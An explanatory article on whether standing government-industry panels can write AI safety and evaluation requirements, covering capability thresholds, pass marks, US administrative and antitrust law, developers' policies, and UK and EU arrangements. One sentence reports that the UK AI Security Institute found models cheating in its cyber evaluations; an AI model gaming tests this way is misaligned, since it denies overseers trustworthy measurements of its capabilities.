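# Can standing government-industry panels set AI safety and evaluation requirements?

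## What such a panel is and what it can be asked to write

A standing government-industry panel is a long-term body that advises a government on the rules for an industry or drafts those rules. Its members come from firms and usually also from government. Governments have long used such panels in fields like aviation and medicines, and in the 2020s the European Union, China and the United States set up comparable bodies for artificial intelligence (AI). It is an open question whether such a body can write only general principles or can also specify which tests a model must take and at which scores its developer must add safeguards.

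The case for a panel starts from the fact that the state has the authority to set rules but developers have much of the knowledge needed to write them. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have the models, their training records and most of the people who know how to test them. The state can forbid a sale, demand a document or impose a fine, but an official who wants a specific rule has to learn, largely from these companies, what a test can measure and what current models score. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments of AI rest on public information, and that a developer that grants deeper access can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Several of its authors work for organisations that assess models, so they have an interest in its recommendation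 of more auditing, but the gap in knowledge between developers and outsiders is hard to dispute.

A government could also close the gap by hiring its own experts or compelling disclosure. A panel differs because the regulated firms help write the rule.

### Neighbouring bodies

Four other arrangements are easy to confuse with a standing panel. In a one-off consultation, an agency publishes a proposal, collects comments and ends the process. Firms may supply the same facts they would bring to a panel, but they don't have to reconcile their views with anyone else's, and nobody reconvenes when the technology changes. A private standards body does reconvene, and it writes technical standards that companies may choose to follow. Officials may attend its meetings, but the body owns the text and no public authority has to answer for it.

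A self-regulatory organisation is a private body, usually funded by its industry, that writes and enforces rules under a public regulator's supervision. FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers, is one example. A regulator is a public authority with statutory power to make binding rules and punish breaches. A standing panel cannot punish anyone, and its drafts bind only if a public authority adopts them, which here means giving them legal or practical force.

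These arrangements overlap. A self-regulatory organisation can convene panels of its own members, and a regulator can copy a private standard into a rule.

### The parts of a requirement

A requirement is a statement of what a developer must do or show, precise enough for an outsider to check compliance. "Developers shall manage cyber risk responsibly" is too vague to qualify, because two honest inspectors could disagree about whether a firm had complied. The table breaks down an example requirement about cyber-attacks. The requirement and all its numbers are invented for illustration.

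| Part | In the example | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A person with little training uses a model to take over a company's network | Evidence on likelihood and damage, then a choice of which hazards deserve a rule |
| Test | Fifty attempts on a simulated company network that the developer has never seen | Mostly technical |
| Effort to draw out the ability | Testers supply hacking tools and allow ten hours of computing per attempt | Technical, with a judgement about cost |
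| Scope threshold | Models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations | Technical evidence and a judgement about burden |
| Capability threshold | With safeguards off, the model takes over the network in 10 or more of 50 attempts, and must then receive stronger safeguards | Judgement, informed by measurement |
| Pass mark | With safeguards on, testers succeed in 4 or fewer of 50 attempts | Judgement, informed by measurement |
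| Statistical uncertainty | The count stands as it is, with no margin for luck | Size of the error: technical. Who bears it: judgement |
| Consequence | No release until the model passes | Judgement, within the law |
| Revision date | The panel reviews the text every twelve months | Pace of change: technical. Tolerance for a stale rule: judgement |

Three of these are easily confused. The scope threshold determines which models or firms a rule covers. Training compute is a popular choice because a developer can calculate it in advance, though it is only loosely related to hacking ability. The capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which a model must receive stronger safeguards. Several frontier developers already publish such levels for their own models. The pass mark is the test result a model must reach, or stay under, to be released. In the example, a model can cross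 the capability threshold and still be released if its safeguards work well enough to meet the pass mark.

The network in the example is a held-out test, meaning an evaluation whose questions are kept from developers so that they cannot train models on them. Otherwise, a good score may show only that the model was trained on the answers. Brundage and colleagues likewise want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming and to choose their own metrics instead of checking ones a company has preselected. This is awkward for a panel that includes firms, because the people best placed to design the test should not see its questions. Such a panel would probably have to write the specification and leave the questions to someone else.

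Testers call the effort to draw out a model's ability "elicitation". A model that fails to break into a network may lack the skill, or it may lack a suitable tool or enough time. A measured score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. A developer that wanted a low score could get one by making little effort to elicit the ability, so a requirement that sets the pass mark but not the level of effort does little to constrain developers.

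Chance also affects whether a model passes. Suppose the drafters want attackers to succeed less than 10 per cent of the time, and so allow at most 4 successes in 50 attempts. If attempts are independent, a model with a true success rate of 15 per cent will still pass about one time in nine, while a model with a true rate of 8 per cent, which ought to pass, will fail about 37 per cent of the time. Allowing at most 1 success in 50 would reduce the first model's chance of passing to about 3 in 1,000, but the second would then fail more than nine times in ten. More attempts would reduce both errors but make testing more expensive. A statistician can calculate these error rates, but not how many wrongly delayed products are worth accepting to avoid one wrongly released one.

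That is a question about the risk limit, the greatest probability and severity of harm that a decision-maker is willing to accept. To connect that limit to the pass mark, someone has to estimate how many people would attempt such an attack. If 1,000 people a year tried with the model's help, and real networks were as easy as the simulated one, a success rate of 8 per cent would mean about 80 takeovers a year. Firms and independent experts can improve these estimates, but they have no special standing to decide whether 80 takeovers a year is tolerable. The firms also earn more if that level of risk is accepted.

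A government cannot cleanly separate the technical parts, which it might give to a panel, from the judgements it would keep for itself. For example, swapping the simulated network for a better-defended one looks like a technical choice, but it lowers every model's score and so has the same effect as relaxing the pass mark. An official who controls the pass mark but leaves the design of the test to the firms therefore gives them part of the decision about risk.

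### From advice to a condition of sale

A panel's text can have four degrees of legal force. The lowest is advice, which an official may ignore without explanation. At the next level, the regulator must either adopt the draft or give reasons for refusing. American law has a weak version of this duty for committees that advise the President. Under the U.S. Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2022), when such a committee submits a public report, the President or a delegate has a year to send Congress either proposals for action or reasons for inaction.

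The third step is adoption by the regulator, after which firms must comply or face a penalty. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI auditing, in which a non-profit body would write standards for auditors and hold them to account. Final government approval would give the standards their legitimacy.

The fourth step makes compliance a condition of sale, so a developer may not put a model on the market until it has met the requirement. A regulator can adopt a test without taking this step, for example by requiring developers only to report the result. Governments can also set conditions as customers, and Brundage and colleagues recommend writing audit requirements into public purchasing. Those conditions affect only firms that want to sell to the government.

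### What American law allows

In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 limits what advisory panels can do, and a constitutional rule on delegation limits how far private parties may go beyond giving advice.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act covers almost any group that a statute, the President or an agency sets up or uses to get advice for the federal government, unless all its members are full-time or permanent part-time federal officers or employees. Marchsteiner's overview for Congress, *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, describes the usual aim of such groups as an exchange of policy ideas among experts and affected parties. A panel with seats for AI companies clearly fits that description. The Act exempts some committees, including the Central Intelligence Agency's and those that advise state governments, and Congress can write an exception into the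 law that creates a particular committee.

The U.S. Code requires a panel covered by the Act to have a membership fairly balanced in the points of view represented, and provisions to prevent inappropriate influence by the appointing authority or any special interest. Meetings must be open to the public, with notice in the Federal Register and detailed minutes, and anyone may inspect the panel's papers, subject to the exemptions in freedom-of-information law. A federal officer must chair or attend every meeting and may adjourn it. The President or the agency head can close part of a meeting on grounds recognised by federal open-meetings law, but must give the reasons in writing. A panel discussing held-out tests would often need that exception, because revealing the questions in public would invalidate the tests.

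Under the Act, a committee only advises federal officials, who make the decisions, unless a statute or presidential directive specifically provides otherwise. The Act also makes it hard to keep a panel standing, because a committee expires after two years unless the President or the agency renews it or a statute sets a different term.

The balance clause regulates the mix of members but not what each member may own. According to *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, a sourcebook entry from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that studies government procedure, the Act itself contains no conflict-of-interest rules for committee members. A conflict of interest is a financial or career stake that could sway a member's judgement on a requirement. The rules on such conflicts come from criminal law, and whether they apply depends on how the government appoints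 the member.

An expert whom an agency appoints for personal judgement normally serves as a "special government employee". The statutory definition, reproduced in the FLRA's *Selected Conflict of Interest Statutes*, covers someone who works for the government for no more than 130 days in any 365. Criminal law bars such employees, with exceptions, from taking part in matters that affect their own or their employer's finances. Under *18 USC 208*, regulations can exempt interests too remote or inconsequential to matter, and the appointing official can certify in writing that the need for a committee member's services outweighs the potential conflict. These rules do not apply to "representative" members, who speak openly for an interest such as an industry. An AI company's engineer may therefore need a waiver to serve as an independent expert but not to represent the company.

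This is more reasonable than it sounds. ACUS's *Conflict of Interest Requirements for Federal Advisory Committees* (1989) argued that the standard for a member should depend on the committee's role and on how well the decision-maker can discount or offset bias. Everyone knows whom a representative speaks for, so an official can allow for it. But that takes expertise, and an official who needed the panel because the government could not judge a cyber test unaided may not be able to separate the engineering judgment in an industry member's advice from the commercial interest.

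#### Private drafting and public decision

The constitutional rule began with *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners negotiate wage and hour terms binding on the rest of the industry. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the people making the rules had interests adverse to those of their competitors (Congressional Research Service, *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine*, 2026). Congress then passed a new law under which boards of producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or modify them. The Court upheld that arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940).

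The U.S. Supreme Court gave the modern statement of the rule in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a 6–3 decision about telephone subsidies. Carriers pay into a fund, and a private non-profit company estimates what the fund will need. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) reviews those estimates, revises them if necessary and sets the rate that carriers must pay. The challengers objected that the FCC rubber-stamped the company's figures. Justice Kagan, for the majority, answered that the legal question is whether a private adviser's proposals need the agency's approval to take effect, not how often the agency overrules them.

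An AI panel therefore has fairly wide latitude. Firms may draft a requirement, including the pass mark, provided a public authority keeps the power to refuse or change it. In the FCC case, however, the company only added up revenues and estimated costs under rules that the agency had written, whereas a pass mark for cyber-attacks is entirely a matter of policy. The coal boards of 1940 are the closer precedent, since they proposed actual prices for their own industry and the Court still approved. Congress must also give the agency itself an "intelligible principle" to follow, a test that courts have applied flexibly.

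The ruling does not guarantee that anyone reads the draft carefully. An agency that lacks the expertise to question a panel's numbers could adopt them all without violating the Constitution.

Courts are divided on whether a private body can enforce federal rules. A 2020 statute let a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, write and enforce rules for thoroughbred racing. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, first struck the law down because the corporation's rulemaking was not subordinate to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), as Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan recounted in a later opinion. Congress then made the FTC the ultimate rulemaker, according to Courthouse News, which fixed the rulemaking problem. In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026) concluded that *Consumers' Research* did not change its view of the enforcement powers, because the corporation could still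 investigate, fine and sue without the FTC's prior approval, and review after the fact was not enough.

The Sixth Circuit disagreed, reasoning that the FTC could review sanctions and use its rulemaking power to require the corporation to ask permission first. The Congressional Research Service reported that petitions to the Supreme Court were pending on 8 September 2026. Until the Court acts, a body can draft AI requirements for an agency's approval with little legal risk, but giving it the power to punish developers as well would be legally uncertain.

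### Why give firms seats at all

The law permits firms to draft requirements, and there are three main arguments for letting them do so. First, firms know things that officials do not, including which tests have become too easy for their models. Second, they can warn that a requirement is impossible, or that it would take a year of work for a trivial gain in safety. Third, a company that has helped write a rule may be more willing to follow it and less likely to sue.

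Each claim can be checked against what older panels did. If firms bring knowledge, their drafts should contain details that the regulator could not have written alone. Feasibility is harder to check, because a firm that finds a rule expensive has an incentive to call it impossible. The useful evidence comes from cases where a regulator went ahead despite that objection. Testing the compliance claim requires comparing firms that had a seat on the panel with firms that did not.

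The first objection to such panels is regulatory capture, in which a rule-maker serves the firms it regulates at the public's expense. This can happen without bad faith, because a panel dominated by engineers from a few companies may sincerely regard those companies' current practice as the sensible standard and adopt it. Lenient requirements are weak evidence of capture, since leniency is sometimes correct. Better evidence would be a proposal that members without a stake supported and firms opposed, and that the panel then dropped or revised to remove the number it specified.

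The other objection is exclusion, the one that troubled the Court in the coal case. Frontier developers compete with smaller companies and with groups that release models freely, and a test with a negligible cost for a large firm could keep a small one out of the market. A scope threshold can instead exempt the small firm altogether, so who is harmed depends on how the requirement is drafted. People who would suffer from a failed safeguard, such as the customers of the company whose network goes down, rarely have the time or money to attend years of technical meetings. A formal right to a seat does little for them unless someone pays for them to attend.

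## Developers' own thresholds and the difficulty of agreeing on one

Several frontier developers have already published their own capability thresholds, so a panel would start by trying to reconcile them. Biological weapons look like the easiest place to begin. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI use for this hazard, and finds that each company's lower threshold covers roughly the same danger, a model that helps people with modest skills or resources make a weapon.

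| Developer and document | The model crosses the threshold if it would | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2 (April 2026) | "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use such weapons | The developer should make "a compelling argument" that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 2025) | give "low to medium resourced actors" help that causes "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Company leaders must accept a written safety case before general release |
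| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025), "High" level | give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to "novice" actors, compared with the tools of 2021 | Safeguards must sufficiently reduce the risk before release |

None of these thresholds is precise enough to be a requirement, since an outsider could not check words like "significantly" or "meaningful". Anthropic acknowledged this problem in its documentation for Claude Opus 4.7, a model from April 2026, where it wrote that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes the lower threshold. It also conceded that many existing models already cross its higher threshold, for help with weapons far worse than past catastrophes, if the wording is read literally, and said it expected to revise that wording.

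Each company also decides for itself whether its model has reached the threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as having reached it. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 had reached its High level but applied the safeguards as a precaution. Google DeepMind judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold. These judgments may all be right, but an outsider can't tell whether they differ because the models differ or because the companies use different standards of proof.

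The documents differ more on cyber-attacks. OpenAI's High level covers a model that can automate whole operations "against reasonably hardened targets". Google DeepMind again refers to expected harm. Anthropic had no cyber threshold when Anterola and colleagues wrote in July 2026. An earlier version of its policy had described the danger but left the threshold undecided, and version 3.0 dropped the category.

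The gap had a practical effect in April 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, runs a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI classified its model as High, added safeguards and restricted some access. Claude Mythos Preview did better on this test but triggered no requirements under Anthropic's policy. Anthropic could still add safeguards voluntarily, but it had made no commitment to do so that others could hold it to.

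The wider industry varies more than these three companies. Sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety policies, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit organisation that tests models, found twelve published policies. Anterola and colleagues summarise its count:

| Element | Policies that contain it, of 12 |
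|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| How often to evaluate | 9 |
| Accountability mechanisms | 12 |

The count shows only whether a policy includes an element, not how strict that element is, so the capability thresholds in the nine policies that have them could be quite different. In its first survey, in August 2024, METR found capability thresholds in every policy it studied. None of the twelve companies is Chinese, so a panel working only from these policies would initially leave out several firms it might most want to cover.

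### A procedure for deriving a common threshold

Anterola and colleagues propose a way to turn such wording into a common minimum that an outsider could check, while leaving any company free to be stricter. They apply the method to cyber-attacks, biological weapons and the automation of AI research. Although they wrote the paper in a research mentoring programme, not for a standards body, it is a useful trial of what a panel's technical staff would have to do.

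For cyber-attacks, the first step is to find a level at which the companies describe similar harm, here OpenAI's High and Google DeepMind's only threshold. The second is to estimate that harm. The authors list the ways in which attackers operate, from bulk phishing to operations by states, and for each they multiply three quantities:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × loss per success

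In their baseline without AI, for example, 80 million phishing attempts a year, with 10 per cent succeeding and each success causing a $10,000 loss, produce $80 billion in annual losses. They repeat the calculation with AI assistance and add up the differences across all types of attack. The third step adjusts the total by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through an online interface and lower for tightly controlled access. It can be higher than 1 if the developer openly releases the model's weights, because users can copy the model and remove its safeguards.

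The fourth step is to choose a test. It must be hard enough that current models don't all score near the top, people outside the developer must have validated it, and it must measure something close to the real danger. The authors reject one popular set of hacking exercises because models already solve about 93 per cent of it, and choose AISI's 32-step attack instead. The last step is to set the threshold. A developer must add safeguards once its model completes the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, in an agreed number of attempts, with a fixed set of tools and a budget of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes).

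This is much closer to a requirement than anything in the companies' own policies. It would have treated GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview alike, and none of the four earlier models in the comparison had completed the attack. But it has two problems.

One difficulty is statistical. To stop a single lucky attempt from deciding the outcome, the rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval, the range of success rates consistent with the result, to be above zero. But with the type of interval chosen (Clopper–Pearson), the lower end is above zero after any success at all. One success in ten attempts gives a lower end of about 0.25 per cent. A single success is therefore enough to cross the threshold, and the outcome depends heavily on how many attempts testers make. A model that succeeds 10 per cent of the time would stay below the threshold about 35 per cent of the time with ten attempts, but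 only about 0.5 per cent of the time with fifty. Firms on a panel would have good reason to argue over the number of attempts.

A panel could fix this by requiring, for example, evidence that the true rate is above 5 per cent. But it would then have to justify the 5 per cent, and the authors chose zero to avoid that argument.

The other problem is that the estimate of harm does not determine the threshold. For a publicly accessible model at the level of Mythos Preview, the authors' central estimate is about $68 billion of additional harm a year. They compare this with $1 billion, a figure taken from a Californian law that applies it to a single incident, and calculate that safeguards would have to cut effective access to about 1.5 per cent of the public level. Nearly all the inputs are the authors' own provisional judgements. The baseline of $500 billion a year has a 90 per cent range from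 $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the adjustments for release conditions have no cited source. The authors acknowledge this and add that the threshold would stand even if the harm figures changed. The threshold is robust to changes in those figures because it marks the point at which models began to do something new, and was not derived from a risk limit.

The companies' wording agrees most on biological weapons, but the procedure yields no threshold for them, and nobody can yet measure a common one. The procedure divides an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection. A threshold would need estimates of how far AI raises the chance of success at each stage, which experts have not yet supplied. AI already helps a great deal with the written knowledge needed at the start. The evidence is much thinner for obtaining materials, stabilising an agent and delivering it, and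 there is no record of sophisticated modern attacks against which to check an estimate. The closest thing to a full test is Anthropic's trials of whether a model helps people write better laboratory protocols. Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just under the factor of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as its signal. However, the samples were small, Anthropic reported no confidence intervals, and outsiders cannot repeat the trials.

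The third hazard is AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI's threshold is a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's is double the normal rate of progress over a year, plausibly because of automation. Google DeepMind refers to progress "substantially accelerating". Anterola and colleagues reconcile the first two by comparing the extra progress each implies. Doubling the rate for a year adds one year's worth of normal progress. Five times the rate adds four years' worth per year, so it adds the same amount in three months. They therefore propose a threshold of five times the normal rate for at least three months.

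They test this on Anthropic's models, using a composite index of many AI tests. Between Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Mythos Preview 134 days later, the score rose from 145 to 161, or about 44 points a year. That is about 2.7 times the earlier trend of about 16 points a year, well below five times.

The common threshold has the advantage that its arithmetic is easy to check, but it is weaker than Anthropic's, one of the thresholds it draws on. If progress continued at 2.7 times the trend for a full year and automation was plausibly the cause, Anthropic would cross its own threshold without ever reaching the common one. The two are equivalent only if acceleration is short and sharp. The less demanding wording was deliberate, because the aim was a minimum that every company had implicitly accepted. A panel that looks for what everyone already accepts will also tend to choose a threshold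 weaker than some companies' own.

The procedure yields one usable trigger for cyber-attacks, after a repair, a lenient threshold for automated research, and nothing yet for biology. Better science would help, since *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a field without a stable scientific consensus. *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, published by the companies' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, calls the measurement of AI safety "relatively immature". Firms can therefore disagree about a threshold in good faith, which also makes it easy for them to disguise a commercial objection as a technical one.

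### How competition acts on a shared threshold

A developer that adds safeguards on its own puts itself at a commercial disadvantage. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now requires a safety review before a model advances from research to internal use and then to release, and that its new requirements slow its releases. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra for this reason. If a rival releases a similar model in the meantime, OpenAI loses customers and the public is hardly safer.

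Developers have written this worry into their policies, most clearly in OpenAI's framework of April 2025. OpenAI may lower its requirements if it confirms that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm and announce the change, and it must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic's policy had a similar clause in version 2.2. Version 3.0, which replaced it in February 2026, calls safety "a collective action problem", because the level of catastrophic risk depends on several developers. Google DeepMind's framework says that its measures will protect society only if other relevant organisations offer similar protection.

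Such clauses have a sound argument behind them, since a safeguard on one model prevents little harm if attackers can use another that is just as capable. But under OpenAI's clause, the least careful developer sets the level that the others need only exceed. A shared requirement would solve this problem only among the firms it covers. In November 2026, ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a declaration agreeing to develop and follow common technical standards. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, reported that Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments had not signed, and that enforcement was unclear.

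Competition can also lead a firm to ask for strict rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford, which economists call raising rivals' costs. When OpenAI called for mandatory safety rules aimed at the largest developers, TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* pointed out that such rules would affect OpenAI but could also strengthen firms rich enough to comply. This suggests a possible motive but is not evidence that OpenAI had it. A panel would do better to look at what the firm proposes, because a scope threshold that exempts small developers is hard to explain as an attempt to burden them.

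The choice of test gives firms a less visible way to compete. Scores on CyberGym, a collection of real software flaws for models to exploit, can depend heavily on the set-up. Anterola and colleagues report a top success rate of about 20 per cent on the full set of 1,507 tasks, while OpenAI reported 81.8 per cent for GPT-5.5 on a subset with its own internal tools. Different models and tasks probably explain much of the gap, and nothing suggests that OpenAI chose its subset to mislead. But a firm with a seat on a panel could propose whichever version puts its model on the side of a threshold that the firm prefers, and could give a plausible technical reason. Results also depend on how many tokens a model may use. AISI's researchers found that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on their simulated attacks by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling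 off.

Finally, a firm can withhold data. To check whether restricted access keeps attackers out, an auditor would need to know how often false identities get through and how often users evade monitoring or use prompts to bypass a model's safeguards. Developers hold most of these figures and have little reason to volunteer bad ones, but they do have a reason to share evidence that a proposed threshold is impractical. A panel that relies on voluntary disclosure will therefore receive selective evidence, even if every document is accurate.

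Some proposals try to reduce these pressures in advance. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want thresholds for when automated AI research would pose severe risks, but insist that government measures should not systematically disadvantage more cautious developers. A uniform threshold might meet this condition, but a voluntary one probably would not, since only cautious developers would follow it.

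### Five firms and one threshold

An example with invented figures shows how much the threshold depends on who sets it. Five firms, A to E, have models that score 20, 35, 45, 60 and 80 per cent respectively on a test of dangerous capability. A model that scores at or above the threshold must receive costly safeguards. Each firm wants the threshold one point above its own score, so that it pays nothing and every higher-scoring rival pays. Their first choices are therefore 21, 36, 46, 61 and 81 per cent, and each firm likes a threshold less the further it is from its first choice.

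If the panel needs unanimity, each firm will block any threshold that its own model would reach. Firm E's model scores 80, so Firm E blocks every threshold up to 80. The lowest threshold all the firms will accept is therefore 81, which no existing model reaches, so none needs safeguards.

Under majority vote, the threshold is 46, which is firm C's first choice. Firms C, D and E prefer it to anything lower, and A, B and C prefer it to anything higher. D and E must add safeguards, but C doesn't have to. The result depends only on the middle firm's preference, so it would be the same if every model were twice as dangerous at the same score.

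A regulator could start from the risk limit instead. Suppose its experts estimate that models scoring 40 or more would cause more harm than ministers would accept. The regulator sets the threshold at 40, and C, D and E must add safeguards. This is the only one of the three methods that bases the threshold on harm, but it depends on the estimate. If firms withheld data and the experts arrived at 50, C would not have to add safeguards, just as under majority vote.

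If E has already paid for safeguards, a low threshold costs it nothing more and forces its rivals to spend. Its preferred threshold therefore falls from 81 to 20, which covers every developer.

| Who decides | Before E has paid | After E has paid |
|---|---|---|
| All five firms, unanimously | 81: no model needs safeguards | 61: only E's, which already has them |
| A majority of the firms | 46: D and E | 36: C, D and E |
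| The regulator | 40: C, D and E | 40: C, D and E |

With E on their side, A and B can outvote C and D, and the majority's threshold falls to 36. That requires safeguards from the same three firms as the regulator's threshold does, but only by coincidence. A threshold of 36 would wrongly exempt B if the unacceptable danger began at 30, and would make C pay for safeguards its model didn't need if the danger began at 50. A leader's support for a strict rule can improve safety, but it doesn't show that the rule is set at the right level.

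The unanimous result also changes, to 61, but this has no practical effect. The panel could announce that it had agreed on a common threshold and that the most capable model complied with it.

Real firms also care about their reputation, their legal liability and their staff's opinions, so they would not all bargain this narrowly. Scores also change, and a firm expecting to reach 60 next year would vote with that in mind. But the example shows why the distribution of seats matters. If A and B had no seats, C, D and E would settle by majority on 61 instead of 46, even before E had paid for anything. A firm that could add friendly members to the panel might get the result it wants without persuading anyone.

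### The steel-conduit vote

Steel manufacturers did this in the United States in 1980. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body with more than 30,000 members from industry, insurance, the fire services and government, publishes the National Electrical Code. Many state and local governments wrote the code into law with little or no change. Insurers and testing laboratories also relied on it, so a product the code did not approve was very hard to sell.

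The code approved steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires in buildings. Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, proposed adding its product to the next edition. One of the association's expert panels approved the proposal, which then needed a simple majority at the annual meeting.

Allied Tube & Conduit, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, met with other steel interests and agreed to pack that meeting with new members. They recruited 230 people, 155 of them through Allied. Allied's recruits included a sales director's wife and staff from divisions that sold no electrical products. The steel group spent more than $100,000 on memberships and attendance. Its leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell people when and how to vote. None of the recruits spoke on the proposal, and few had the technical documents needed to follow the discussion. The proposal to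 allow plastic conduit was rejected by 394 votes to 390.

Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which found that the steel group had circumvented the rules but not broken them. Indian Head then sued under antitrust law and won $3.8 million in damages, which the law triples. American law generally lets competitors lobby the government together, even for a rule that would hurt their rivals. Allied's main defence was that influencing the code was a form of lobbying, since so many governments adopted it. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) because the association was a private body whose members included firms with a financial interest in the result. Allied had taken part in the decision itself, rather than only trying to persuade the people making it.

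The case raised a real safety question, because plastic conduit might give off toxic fumes in a fire. The expert panel had been able to consider that question, but the packed meeting overrode its judgement by a vote. The steel group won by only four votes and could not have done so without its recruits. On an AI panel of perhaps twenty members, two or three with undisclosed ties to one developer could have the same effect.

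#### What competitors may agree on

Antitrust law does not forbid competitors from writing safety standards together. Courts usually judge such standards under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. But agreements to fix prices or restrict output are normally illegal regardless of any claimed benefits.

A common method for testing a model's hacking ability clearly resembles a standard. So does an exchange of information about newly discovered dangers, provided that firms leave out prices and commercial plans. A pact among five developers to release nothing before next summer looks more like a restriction on output, even if its purpose is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned competitive bidding on the ground that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court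 refused to accept the danger of competition itself as a defence. A capability threshold lies somewhere between a common testing method and a pact to delay releases, because it is a technical standard that may delay products.

The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 gives standards bodies some antitrust protection. Courts must judge them under the rule of reason, and a body that notifies the government of its work faces ordinary damages instead of triple. To qualify, a body must follow open and balanced procedures. The Act does not protect the firms that take part, so it would not have helped Allied.

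These firms' antitrust risk depends on who makes the final decision. If they jointly ask an agency to adopt a threshold and the agency does so on its own judgement, the law on lobbying generally protects them from liability for the resulting rule. If they first agree privately to apply the threshold among themselves, a competitor can challenge that agreement. Political endorsement does not change this, so the voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 does not by itself create an antitrust exemption. The constitutional rule on delegation requires a public authority to adopt a private draft before it can bind anyone, and such adoption is also the safest route for the companies.

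### Who sets the limit in the United Kingdom

Two British documents from the autumn of 2026 divide this work differently. On 12 October, AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which sets out the practices it considers most urgent and how it will work with industry and others to develop them. This gives the central role to a government body with its own testers, which need not take developers' word for what a test can measure. In July, for instance, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability, which anyone setting a threshold on such tests would need to know. But AISI is not a regulator and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation for access to models, which gives it a reason to avoid quarrelling with them.

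Five weeks later, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published the second document, *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It lists ten gaps in British safeguards, the first being a lack of definitions of acceptable harm and of risk thresholds. The committee writes that decisions about which risks society should accept, and what safeguards they require, "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". As SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, summarises the proposal, ministers would set the limits, AISI would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the requirements. Developers had told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that they apply different thresholds and judge their own compliance.

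The two documents are compatible if AISI and the developers work out how to test a model while ministers decide how much harm is tolerable. In the example of the five firms, AISI would tell ministers what harm to expect at each score, and ministers would choose a risk limit, which would lead to the threshold of 40. However, the committee also reserves the choice of safeguards for government. Its recommendations bind nobody unless the government acts on them.

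The order of events may matter more than the division of labour. The government announced on 1 December, in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, and asked companies to work with it. Two weeks earlier, the committee had found that Britain had no definition of acceptable risk. Any numerical threshold in those standards will imply one, so unless ministers define acceptable risk first, AISI and the companies will in effect do it for them.

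## The European code of practice and the panels around it

The European Union passed its AI Act before anyone had settled the technical details. The Act, in force since August 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Systemic risks are, roughly, large-scale harms that come from the most advanced capabilities. The Act does not specify which tests a developer must run or how much risk may remain, so an outsider could not tell from the text alone whether a developer had complied.

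A code of practice supplies some of the missing detail. The Act gives the job of organising it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Office may invite developers to help draft it, while civil society, academics and other industries "may support the process".

The Act itself sets the threshold for the systemic-risk duties, so the drafters had no say over which models those duties cover. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. By a common approximation, training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token of text. A model with 100 billion parameters would therefore need about 9 × 10^24 operations to train on 15 trillion tokens, just below the threshold, and 1.2 × 10^25 to train on 20 trillion, which is above it. The Commission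 can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses none.

### What a firm gains by signing

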